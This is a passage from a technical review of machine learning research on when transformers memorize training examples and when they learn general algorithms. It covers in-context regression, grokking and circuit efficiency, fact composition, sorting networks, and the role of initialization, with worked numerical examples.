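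A version with a single weight shows the two methods. Suppose the rule is *y* = *wx* plus noise, and the training tasks had slopes of −1, 0.5 and 2. The prompt comes from a new task with a slope of 1.2 and gives the points (1, 1.2) and (2, 2.4). The memorizing method lets each stored slope vote with a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 0.25, as in most of the experiments, the votes are:

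| Stored slope | Sum of squared errors | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24.2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 82% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 18% |

The weighted average is 0.77. With more examples, the estimate settles on 0.5, the nearest stored slope. This method is the best possible if every prompt comes from a training task, but it can't learn a slope it hasn't stored.

The general method is ridge regression, which calculates the slope directly from the examples:

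*w* = (sum of *x* × *y*) / (sum of *x*² + σ²)

This gives 6 / 5.25 = 1.14, and more examples bring it closer to 1.2.

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer performed like a method that memorizes those tasks. It did as well as possible on them and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it performed more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks, but its error on the training tasks was no longer the lowest possible.

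Training on more sequences per task moved the transformer toward the memorizing method when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but toward ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. A smaller transformer switched at around 2,900 tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered this threshold, while more layers or longer internal vectors raised it.

This test measures performance on unfamiliar tasks more than on hard ones. The new rules came from the same distribution as the training rules, and the prompts were no longer than those used in training. A transformer that passes could still fail on a longer prompt, such as one with a hundred examples.

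### Fit against complexity

The transformer's use of ridge regression is puzzling because memorizing fits the training data better. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They trained transformers on regression, classification, and a simpler task with balls and urns.

In the urn task, each sequence shows the colors of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the transformer predicts the next color. The memorizing method compares the draws with every urn from training. The general method needs only the counts:

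chance of red = (reds so far + 1) / (draws so far + number of colors)

With eight colors and four reds in ten draws, this gives 5/18, or 28%.

The formula is the same however many urns there are, whereas the memorizing method has to store the contents of each one. More variety therefore makes memorizing more complex without affecting the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues express the balance between the two as

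log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1 − α) × (advantage in fit) − (extra complexity)

where N is the number of training steps and γ and α are constants. A third constant determines how heavily complexity counts. To measure complexity, they wrote each method as a program, compressed the program together with its data, and took the smallest file size.

Early in training, N is small and complexity dominates, which favors the general method. The memorizing method's better fit matters more as training continues, and that method can eventually become the favored one. The transformers behaved this way for intermediate numbers of tasks. They first acted like the general method and later like the memorizing one, which reverses the order seen in grokking.

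More tasks delay the switch, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the extra complexity makes the switch take four times as long, even if the advantage in fit stays the same.

Wurgaft and colleagues chose the three constants to match some of the training runs, then used the theory to predict the transformers' outputs. The predictions explained an average of 97% of the variation in regression and agreed with the transformer 92% of the time in classification. The theory also fits the effect of network size. Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorizing, as if complexity mattered less in a larger network. Raventós and colleagues had similarly found that larger transformers needed more tasks before they switched to ridge regression.

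The two studies disagree about what happens when there are very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training brings the transformer closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift toward memorizing even with many tasks, so the threshold might only mark the point where the drift becomes too slow to notice. But they showed this drift in the urn task, and regression may behave differently. Their formula also allows the general solution to last, because with enough tasks the two methods give almost the same outputs. Memorizing then fits the data only slightly better, and the transformer may never switch to it.

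The theory itself has limitations. It predicts outputs on tasks from training, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave new tasks for later work. It models each output as a weighted average of the outputs of two methods, but a close match between that average and the network's outputs doesn't show that the network contains two separate mechanisms. The size of a compressed program is also only a rough guide to how hard a method is for a transformer to implement, which Wurgaft and colleagues consider a crucial limitation.

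Other tasks allow more than two methods. Park and colleagues identified four methods in transformers trained on sequences from a limited set of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the methods differ in whether they memorize or generalize, and in whether they use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also compares four ideal predictors and finds that a generalizing predictor overtakes one of the memorizing ones as the number of tasks grows. With unlimited memory, the better memorizing predictor should always fit the training data best, but limits in the network's design could reverse this when there are many tasks. On both accounts, variety favors the general method only because memorizing places demands on the network.

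### Adding a few hard examples

A more direct way to increase variety is to mix a few hard examples into an easy training set. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried this with multiplication in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*. Transformers trained only to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits got nearly all of these products right, but failed completely when the longer number had six digits.

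Jelassi and colleagues then replaced 50 of the 5,000 long factors in the training set with 35-digit numbers. Accuracy on 35-digit numbers rose to almost 100%, and the network could still multiply five-digit ones. When they instead trained the network on short numbers first and 35-digit numbers afterwards, it needed about 1,000 of the 35-digit numbers and could no longer multiply the short ones.

The figure of 50 probably understates how many examples the network was trained on. Jelassi and colleagues describe fixing the long factors but drawing a new three-digit factor each time. Over 1,500 passes, the network would have received 75,000 products of 35-digit numbers, tens of thousands of them different, though that is still very few compared with all the possible products.

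The number of long factors the network needed grew slowly with the size of the training set. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 30 in a set of 1,000 (3%), 70 in a set of 10,000 (0.7%) and 100 in a set of 100,000 (0.1%). More easy data therefore made it slightly harder to extend multiplication to longer numbers. With fewer than 25 long factors in the set of 5,000, the network didn't learn to multiply 35-digit numbers at all.

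Extra examples should target whatever makes an instance hard, which isn't always its length. In the same study, a network trained only on sums of numbers with up to five digits got 57% of twenty-digit sums right. Nearly all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row, so extra twenty-digit sums with few carries would probably have taught it little. Even well-chosen examples may not be enough if the network can't implement the solution. The one-layer addition networks, for example, became no more accurate with extra examples of long carries.

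### Does this still count as learning from easy instances?

Jelassi and colleagues found that a network trained to multiply learned only the lengths it had seen. After training with 35-digit numbers, it could multiply those but not numbers of other lengths above five digits. When they added only even lengths, it failed on odd ones. To get more than 95% right at every length from 6 to 35, they had to include all of those lengths in training, using 500 long factors in total. This doesn't count as length generalization under the usual definition, because the training set contains numbers as long as those in the test.

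A network that has learned a general algorithm for multiplication should not fail at 35 digits when it can handle 34 and 36. By this test, the network trained on the mixed set learned separate solutions for particular lengths, or at least a procedure with some part that it had to learn separately for each length.

The second possibility seems more likely to me than thirty unrelated solutions, because the short examples evidently helped.

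 Jelassi and colleagues say that 500 long numbers alone would be far too few to teach a network to multiply at all these lengths.

The format of the problems suggests that the separate part could be learning where the digits go. Jelassi and colleagues wrote each number from its leading digit and filled the remaining places with padding, so the last digit of the product appears in a different place for each length. A network could learn from short numbers how to multiply digits and handle carries, and need the long examples mainly to learn the positions.

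The network's mistakes on lengths missing from its training could test this explanation. Suppose it trains only on even lengths and is then given a 33-digit problem. If most digits of its answer are right but one place off, it has a reusable step for multiplying and lacks only the placement. If the digits are wrong even after allowing for a shift, it probably learned each length separately. A network that had learned both the step and a rule for placement should also multiply numbers longer than 35 digits without training on any.

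## When does longer training replace memorized answers with an algorithm?

More varied examples can lead a network to a general rule, but sometimes longer training on the same examples is enough. A network may memorize its training examples and fail on all others, then start getting the others right long after it has stopped making mistakes in training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this late improvement in *Grokking* and named it "grokking".

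### Filling in a table

Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on tables of operations, including division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The researchers trained the network on half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 49 comes after 48.

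The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). On the withheld half of the examples, it improved very little before 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to get nearly everything right.

Networks trained on less data took longer to generalize. In one task, a network learned to combine shuffles of five objects from part of the full table of combinations. When the training set held around 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less increased the median training time needed to reach 99% accuracy on withheld examples by 40–50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the table takes five to eight times as long as one trained on 30%. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and withheld examples rose more closely together.

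Longer training didn't always help. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network had only memorized its examples by the end of the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

### The rule forms before accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the others rose only after about 10,000 passes through the data. That rise looked sudden, but they found that the network had been building the rule for thousands of steps before it.

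The finished network added by rotating around circles, with five key frequencies. Because Nanda and colleagues knew this, they could look for the same frequencies in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss, which is lower the more probability the network gives to the right answer. Loss can keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%, as the network becomes more confident. They split the logits into waves and calculated two versions of the loss:

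- Restricted loss keeps only the waves that the finished mechanism uses. It falls when that mechanism can answer without help.
- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and uses only the training pairs. It stays low as long as memorized answers are enough.

Training then divides into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
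| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network gradually switches from memorized answers to rotation, but this doesn't show in its training or test accuracy. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase, when the network removes the memorized answers.

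The remaining memorizing weights produce wrong answers on pairs that were withheld from training. Suppose that on one such pair, the rotation mechanism adds 6 to the logit of the right answer, while the memorizing weights add 8 to the logit of a wrong one, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the 6 grows to 7.5 and the 8 shrinks to 7, the network gets it right. Two smooth changes can therefore produce a sudden jump in accuracy on withheld pairs. Accuracy on training pairs stays the same because both mechanisms support the same answer.

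*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same three phases in networks that learned other group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining shuffles. But restricted and excluded loss are useful only to someone who knows the final mechanism, so Nanda and colleagues couldn't use them to predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, and that this has worked most completely for grokking.

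Weight decay seems to drive the change. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. Weaker weight decay made grokking take much longer, and these networks didn't grok at all without weight decay or another form of regularization.

### Confidence per unit of weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues propose a reason for this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. With weight decay, training minimizes

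total loss = average loss on the training examples + ½α × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Larger logits make correct answers more confident and reduce the first term, but they usually require larger weights, which increase the second. If two mechanisms both fit the training data, training should favor the one that produces the same logits with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call this mechanism more efficient.

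A memorizing mechanism must store something new for almost every example added to the training set, so its weights must grow. A general mechanism doesn't need larger weights because it already gets the new example right. Memorizing should therefore require smaller weights than the general mechanism when the training set is very small, and larger weights when it is large. At some critical dataset size, the two should require weights of the same size.

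A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let P be the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) that a mechanism needs to add one unit to the right answer's logit. Suppose P is always 1 for the general mechanism and D/1,000 for the memorizing one, where D is the number of training examples. If each mechanism's weights grow in proportion to its logits, the cheapest way to reach a given total is

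general contribution / memorized contribution = (P of memorizing / P of general)²

| Training examples | P of memorizing | General mechanism's share of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 94% |

The critical size here is 1,000. The strength of the weight decay, α, doesn't appear in the formula because it scales the penalty on both mechanisms by the same factor. Stronger weight decay might speed up the change, but it shouldn't alter which mechanism the network ends up using.

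In a network with several layers, logits can grow faster than the weights. In the simplified model that Varma and colleagues analyze, this can cause the network to use only the mechanism that needs smaller weights to produce the same logits, instead of a mix of both mechanisms.

Efficiency explains which mechanism the network ends up using, but explaining the delay also requires assuming that the general mechanism is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two ready-made lookup tables, a general one that was right on all examples and another that was right only on the training examples, and let gradient descent adjust how much each contributed. They got grokking when the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When both strengthened equally fast, there was no delay, and when the general table was less efficient, it never took over. It is still unknown why general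 mechanisms develop more slowly in real networks.

### Losing the rule again

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113 by measuring how large a network's weights must be to produce the same logits by memorizing or by the general mechanism. For memorizing, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. For the general mechanism, they used networks with more than 95% of their output in the waves that rotation produces. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the general ones did not. The weight sizes needed varied considerably between random seeds.

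The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they got every sum right, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to almost zero. The remaining examples were all consistent with the rule the networks had learned, but there were too few to make the rule more efficient than memorizing. As predicted, the drop happened at the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this reversal "ungrokking" and also found it in other modular arithmetic tasks and in tasks that involve combining shuffles.

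Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and get only some withheld pairs right. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly ended this way, and one of them reached 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before getting everything right.

The reversal is the more convincing result because it was a surprising prediction and it happened where the theory predicted it would. The partial cases are rarer, and the theory would also have been consistent with one mechanism dominating completely every time.

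A single critical size can't fully explain the outcome. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. So the outcome also depends on which mechanisms the network has already found. Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

Grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues' best-known run, which took almost a million steps, used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a bias similar to weight decay's, which would act more slowly. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) instead attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it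 on algorithmic tasks. The two explanations are compatible if large weights are one of several things that can delay the general solution.

Networks can also switch from a general method to memorized tasks while their data stay the same, as Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers did. Varma and colleagues mention a related finding by Singh and colleagues. A network trained without weight decay initially copied from its prompt but later relied on memorized answers, whereas the copying remained strong with weight decay. Varma and colleagues think efficiency explains this too, but they didn't test that explanation.

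### A heuristic bundle could pass the same test

Accuracy on withheld pairs shows that a network can fill the gaps in a table, but not that it can handle larger instances. Addition modulo 113 has no larger instances, because the network has tokens only for the numbers 0 to 112 and every problem has exactly two of them. Power and colleagues point out that earlier work on algorithmic tasks often tested longer sequences, whereas their own interest was in learning from limited data.

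In ordinary addition, where larger instances do exist, the bundle of 424 rules for two-digit sums could pass the same test, because once a network has these rules, more two-digit examples don't make them less efficient. The efficiency argument therefore explains why training might replace a lookup table of 8,100 sums, but not why it would replace the 424 rules with column addition.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation relies on mechanisms either memorizing or generalizing, with nothing in between. A heuristic bundle is in between, since it covers many unseen cases but not all. Its efficiency depends less on the number of examples than on the range of numbers they cover. If the efficiency argument extends to bundles, adding longer numbers to the training set should favor column addition more than adding more short ones or training for longer. None of the grokking experiments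 described here tested this.

### Composing and comparing facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can apply a grokked rule to facts it has never used with that rule. They trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from them. In the composition task, a network had to combine two facts. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964.

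The networks were trained on every individual fact, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any training conclusion. This allowed two tests, one on new conclusions from facts that had appeared in other training conclusions, and one on conclusions from the 5% that had appeared only on their own.

In one experiment, after about 14,000 steps, the network got over 99% of the training examples right but no more than 9.2% of new conclusions from familiar facts. Its accuracy on those conclusions approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. It made no progress on conclusions from the set-aside facts, even when Wang and colleagues trained it for two million steps.

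Patching activations at different points in training showed how the grokked network combined facts. To answer when Barack's wife was born, the lower layers look up the first fact and find Michelle, and the upper layers then look up her year of birth. That year therefore has to be stored in the upper layers. If no training conclusion used that fact as its second step, nothing in training led the network to store it there. The network can still give Michelle's year of birth when asked directly, but it can't use that fact to answer the question about Barack's wife.

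This circuit has one mark of a general algorithm, an intermediate result that the answer depends on. But it doesn't reuse the same step for both lookups, because each has its own memory. When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers and the last four share weights, the network did learn to combine the set-aside facts, although more slowly than the familiar ones.

A comparison task needed no such change. The network learned attributes such as people's ages and had to say whether one person was younger than, older than or the same age as another. It again grokked, but this time it also succeeded with people whose ages it had learned but never seen compared in training. The lower layers look up both ages in parallel, so one copy of each fact is enough, and the upper layers compare the two values.

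In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out some people's ages and gave only some comparisons between them and others. The network correctly answered 99.3% of questions about pairs of these people, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing ages from the comparisons.

The delay in the composition task depended on the ratio of conclusions to single facts, not on the total amount of data. With 7.2 training conclusions per usable fact, a network that memorizes everything has to store 38,000 facts and 273,600 conclusions. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 entries. A higher ratio increases the storage needed for memorizing relative to that needed for the circuit. At 18 conclusions per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new conclusions before it had finished fitting the training set, so it needed almost no extra training.

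Adding more people and facts at the same ratio didn't speed up generalization relative to memorization, because both then required storing more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size. This fits the efficiency argument. In modular addition, by contrast, more data increases the storage needed for memorized answers but not for the rule.

They also infer that before grokking, the network mostly memorized each conclusion directly. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes this for transformers that share weights between layers. These networks followed the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking, which suggests that grokking connected memorized facts to a structure that already existed. The study also concludes that grokking and the formation of such a circuit can each occur without the other. A late jump in accuracy is therefore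 not enough to identify the mechanism behind it.

Even the successful comparison network was tested only on new combinations of facts, not on longer problems. Every composition question had two steps. A third step would presumably require another lookup higher in the network, with another copy of the facts.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have no small set of examples to memorize over thousands of passes. It isn't obvious what grokking would mean for them.

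In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a delay between memorization and generalization across ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Accuracy typically began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a lot of related text, and the delay was longer for mathematics and code. They call this "local" grokking because it happens at different times for different groups of data.

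This is weaker evidence than the modular addition results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model can have a low loss on text it hasn't trained on yet, so text they call "memorized" isn't necessarily stored in the model. They also grouped the test questions by when the model started answering them consistently, which guarantees a jump in each group's accuracy. They then matched these groups to training text by similarity, which doesn't show that the matched text caused the jump.

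Li and colleagues also compared the routes that different texts take through OLMoE. Each layer of the model has several feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. After the loss on a group of texts had leveled off, the routes for different texts became more alike. The average difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, far more consistently than training loss did. However, these figures come from at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. More similar routes would also be equally consistent with a set of widely shared heuristics and with a general algorithm.

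Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize the use of fine-tuning because it obscures what the model learned in pretraining. They trained small models (35 to 130 million parameters) on ordinary web text and tested them on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each pair, they checked whether the phrase that determines the answer appeared word for word in the training text. Accuracy reached 80% earlier for phrases that had appeared than for those that had not. For five of the six types of grammar tested, this delay in the 60-million-parameter model was larger than in random splits of the same size.

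The comparison separates exposed from unexposed examples more cleanly than Li and colleagues' does, but phrases that appear word for word probably also contain words that are more common. That might have made them easier for the models, and random splits don't control for it. Muckatira and colleagues also selected types of grammar in which accuracy on the unexposed phrases eventually reached 80%, so their results show that such delays can occur, but not how often.

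In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, Nikankin and colleagues found that training strengthened the arithmetic heuristics instead of replacing them. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because neither identified the mechanism that produced the later improvement. Pythia may also have switched from memorized sums to heuristics before the first checkpoint they examined. Longer training is unlikely to replace the heuristics unless the training text contains enough sums outside their range.

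## How do initialization and network design decide the outcome?

Two networks trained on the same examples for the same number of steps can learn different procedures because they start from different random weights. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which networks fall into two clear groups, and found a way to choose a network's group before training starts.

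### Two ways to sort a list

The trained networks were two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. Each example was a list of 16 different whole numbers in random order, which the network had to write out from smallest to largest. At each step, it had to find the smallest number in the list that was larger than the one it had just written. One attention layer is enough for this in principle.

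All the networks learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the attention in the second layer. Some networks kept their full accuracy, while the accuracy of the others fell to almost zero, with almost none in between. The researchers call the first kind "single-stage" and the second kind "two-stage". Switching off the attention in the first layer made every network fail.

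The two-stage networks stayed almost perfect on longer lists, even when a list contained every number in the vocabulary, but the single-stage networks failed. Neither type is obviously a heuristic bundle, since both repeat one step for each number they output.

### Longer lists are more crowded

If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbors in the sorted list is

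average gap = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

and on average a share K/N of the gaps are exactly 1. For numbers up to 256, this gives:

| Length of list | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A list of 16 numbers contains about one pair of consecutive numbers on average, so these pairs are common in training. Several pairs close together are rare. Five consecutive numbers appear in about one list in 8,000. A list of only consecutive numbers appears about once in 4 × 10^22 lists, and each network trained on only about 250 million.

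Crowding makes it hard for a single attention head to pick out the next number. Suppose the head's score falls by 0.1 for each unit that a number lies above the one just written. If the remaining numbers are evenly spaced with a gap *g*, the next one receives

weight = 1 − exp(−0.1 × *g*)

of the attention, or slightly more near the end of the list. This is 78% for a gap of 15, 18% for a gap of 2 and 10% for a gap of 1. The rest goes to numbers further along.

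The real single-stage networks spread their attention in a similar way. About 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention weight at the training length, compared with 8.7 in lists eight times as long. Some spread is harmless, because the networks often gave the right answer even when their attention favored the wrong number. Gatmiry and colleagues think the feed-forward layers choose the right number from a small set of candidates, which is presumably harder when there are more candidates and they are closer together.

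Longer lists also spread attention over more items, so length alone could be the problem. To separate length from crowding, Gatmiry and colleagues tested the networks on short lists of consecutive numbers. The single-stage networks still failed, while the two-stage networks sorted these lists correctly. Training single-stage networks on longer lists, which contain more close neighbors, fixed this weakness. Those trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the steps right in fully consecutive lists, and those trained on lists of 64 got them all right.

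### What the second layer adds

In the two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted order, and the second handles large ones. With the second attention layer switched off, most of these networks still made no mistakes when the next number was exactly one higher, but they could no longer sort a whole random list. Gatmiry and colleagues also forced one layer at a time to attend to a wrong number to see whether the network would write it. Redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the output sometimes worked at a gap of 1 but almost never at a gap of 20, while redirecting the second layer nearly always worked at large gaps.

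At medium gaps, the first layer seems to give the second a rough upper limit, so the second only has to rank the numbers below it. When the network had just written 250 and the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger number, the second layer usually attended to a number between the two. As they raised the number the first layer attended to, the second layer's attention also moved upward, until it leveled off at around 300. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

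This upper limit looks like an intermediate result that the answer depends on, but the two-stage networks don't have a fully general algorithm, since every network, single-stage or two-stage, failed abruptly when a gap exceeded a certain size. Tests on longer lists can't reveal this weakness because longer lists have smaller gaps.

Two-stage networks also needed long enough training lists. Those trained on lists of at least 16 numbers generalized almost perfectly to lists of 256, while none of those trained on shorter lists generalized perfectly. Among the two-stage networks trained on lists of four, those whose first layer attended more to the unsorted list when the gap was 1 tended to do better on long lists (a correlation of 0.77). This supports the idea that their success depends on the first layer handling small gaps.

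### Choosing the solution before training

Each layer's weights start as random numbers around zero, with a standard deviation that the researcher sets. Gatmiry and colleagues made one layer's starting weights slightly larger than the other's and trained 100 networks for each setting, using numbers up to 128:

| Layer 1 scale | Layer 2 scale | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
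| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

A layer with larger starting weights may receive larger gradients and therefore develop first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes useful, little error remains to train the second. Making the second layer larger doesn't always work, because some networks then relied on it too much and did worse on long lists.

Without this adjustment, a researcher could train several networks and keep the best. At a rate of 26%, ten networks include at least one two-stage network 95% of the time. But accuracy on lists of 16 doesn't show which networks are two-stage, so the researcher also needs to test them on long or crowded lists.

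Task difficulty and network size also matter. With numbers up to 64, nearly all networks were single-stage, and with numbers up to 512, most were two-stage. Lengthening the network's internal vectors had the opposite effect. With numbers up to 256, all the networks with 32-entry vectors were two-stage, and none of those with 80-entry vectors were. Neighboring numbers are harder to tell apart when the range is larger and easier when the vectors are longer, so the second layer seems to contribute when the task is hard for the first layer alone.

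### More layers and more heads

Gatmiry and colleagues found a similar pattern in four-layer networks. When all layers started at the same scale, none of the 50 networks could sort with its first attention layer alone. When they halved the starting scale of the later layers, 14 of the 50 could. These 14 failed on longer lists, while the networks that used two or more layers succeeded.

However, a second attention head in the same layer also solved the problem. With two heads per layer, one-layer networks sorted longer lists successfully, and so did two-layer networks, even single-stage ones. The advantage of the two-stage networks therefore doesn't come from depth itself. The two heads in one layer may also divide the work by gap size, but nobody has tested this.

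This limits what the sorting result implies for language models, which have many heads in every layer. Training them may never involve this particular choice between solutions. But a small change in the starting weights can probably also determine which inputs a language model fails on.

### Finding the minimum and making change

In sorting, two-stage networks generalize better than single-stage ones. This is a counterexample to the idea that simpler solutions generalize better, because single-stage networks use less of the network. Gatmiry and colleagues got the opposite result when the same kind of network only had to find the smallest number in a list. After training on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, single-stage networks did better than two-stage ones on longer lists.

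The two kinds again fail on different inputs. The two-stage networks have trouble when many numbers lie close to the minimum. The single-stage networks cope better with these lists but worse with repeated numbers, which this task allowed. If the second-smallest number appears *n* times, the copies together attract more attention than the minimum unless the minimum's score is higher by at least

log *n*

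which is 2.3 for ten copies.

Longer lists crowd values together much more often than they produce many copies of one value. Neighboring values are about 240 apart on average in a list of 16, but only about 4 apart in a list of 1,024. Even in the longer list, any particular value appears 0.25 times on average. The two-stage networks' weakness therefore shows up much more often as lists grow.

In a third task, the network had to pay an amount by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12, paying 20 leaves 8, then 3, 2, 1 and 0. This method doesn't always use the fewest coins, since four coins of 5 also make 20. The networks trained on sets of eight coins. Those that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets, but they didn't form two clear groups, and the relationship was weaker than in sorting.

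These results show that the number of attention layers, which is only one measure of simplicity, can't predict which network will succeed. It is more useful to check which inputs each solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common as instances grow.

### Luck in addition and counting

Learning addition also depends on the starting weights. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers on sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. The networks wrote the units digit first, and digits in the same column had the same letter label. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (shown here in the usual digit order).

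All ten networks were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer ones varied widely. The best got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Some of this variation came from the order of the training examples, since networks with identical starting weights gave different results when the order changed. At least one of the three sets of starting weights did well regardless of the order.

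Stronger weight decay made success slightly more likely but didn't guarantee it. Larger networks weren't more consistent. A network with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than one with 268 million.

The errors suggest that many of these networks had learned column addition but applied it imprecisely. Excluding two networks that got almost no answers right, over 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Errors were also about equally common with and without carries, so a shortcut for carries probably didn't cause them. A network that gets 80% of 100-digit sums right gets only about one digit in 450 wrong, assuming its errors are independent. The two failed networks may have learned a different procedure or had trouble finding the right digits.

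Ten runs are enough to show that results vary, but not how they are distributed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained 200 networks of each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trains one network of each size could easily mistake that jump for the size at which networks become able to learn the task.

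Zhao and colleagues trained networks on a simpler task, counting from one number up to another, with counts of up to 30 numbers. The one-layer networks were all nearly perfect at this length but failed at 60, whatever their width or random seed. Some four-layer networks succeeded at 60, but the share that did first fell and then rose again as the networks became wider.

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in networks that learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, one that moves the sentence's first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

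Of 80 six-layer networks trained on one mix of sentences, most always applied the correct rule, while some always applied the wrong one, a shortcut. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, as if they applied neither rule consistently. The deeper networks were therefore more likely to learn one of the two rules consistently.

### Starting with smaller weights

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) changed the scale of the whole network's initial weights. Their transformers read a number followed by two instructions. Instruction 1 adds 5, instruction 2 adds 1, instruction 3 subtracts 2 and instruction 4 subtracts 8, so 50 followed by 1 and 2 gives 56.

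The researchers trained the networks on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions with the right answers. For "3, then 4", they deliberately used a wrong answer, subtracting 6 instead of 10. They withheld "4, then 3". A network that applies the instructions one after the other should subtract 10 for the withheld pair, and a network that ignores their order should subtract 6.

Networks with small starting weights subtracted 10, and networks with larger ones subtracted 6. With still larger starting weights, deeper networks had trouble even with new examples of familiar pairs. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network with small weights has to build up its capacity gradually, which favors the solution with the fewest parts. That solution requires learning four single instructions, while the alternative requires learning ten pairs, ignoring order.

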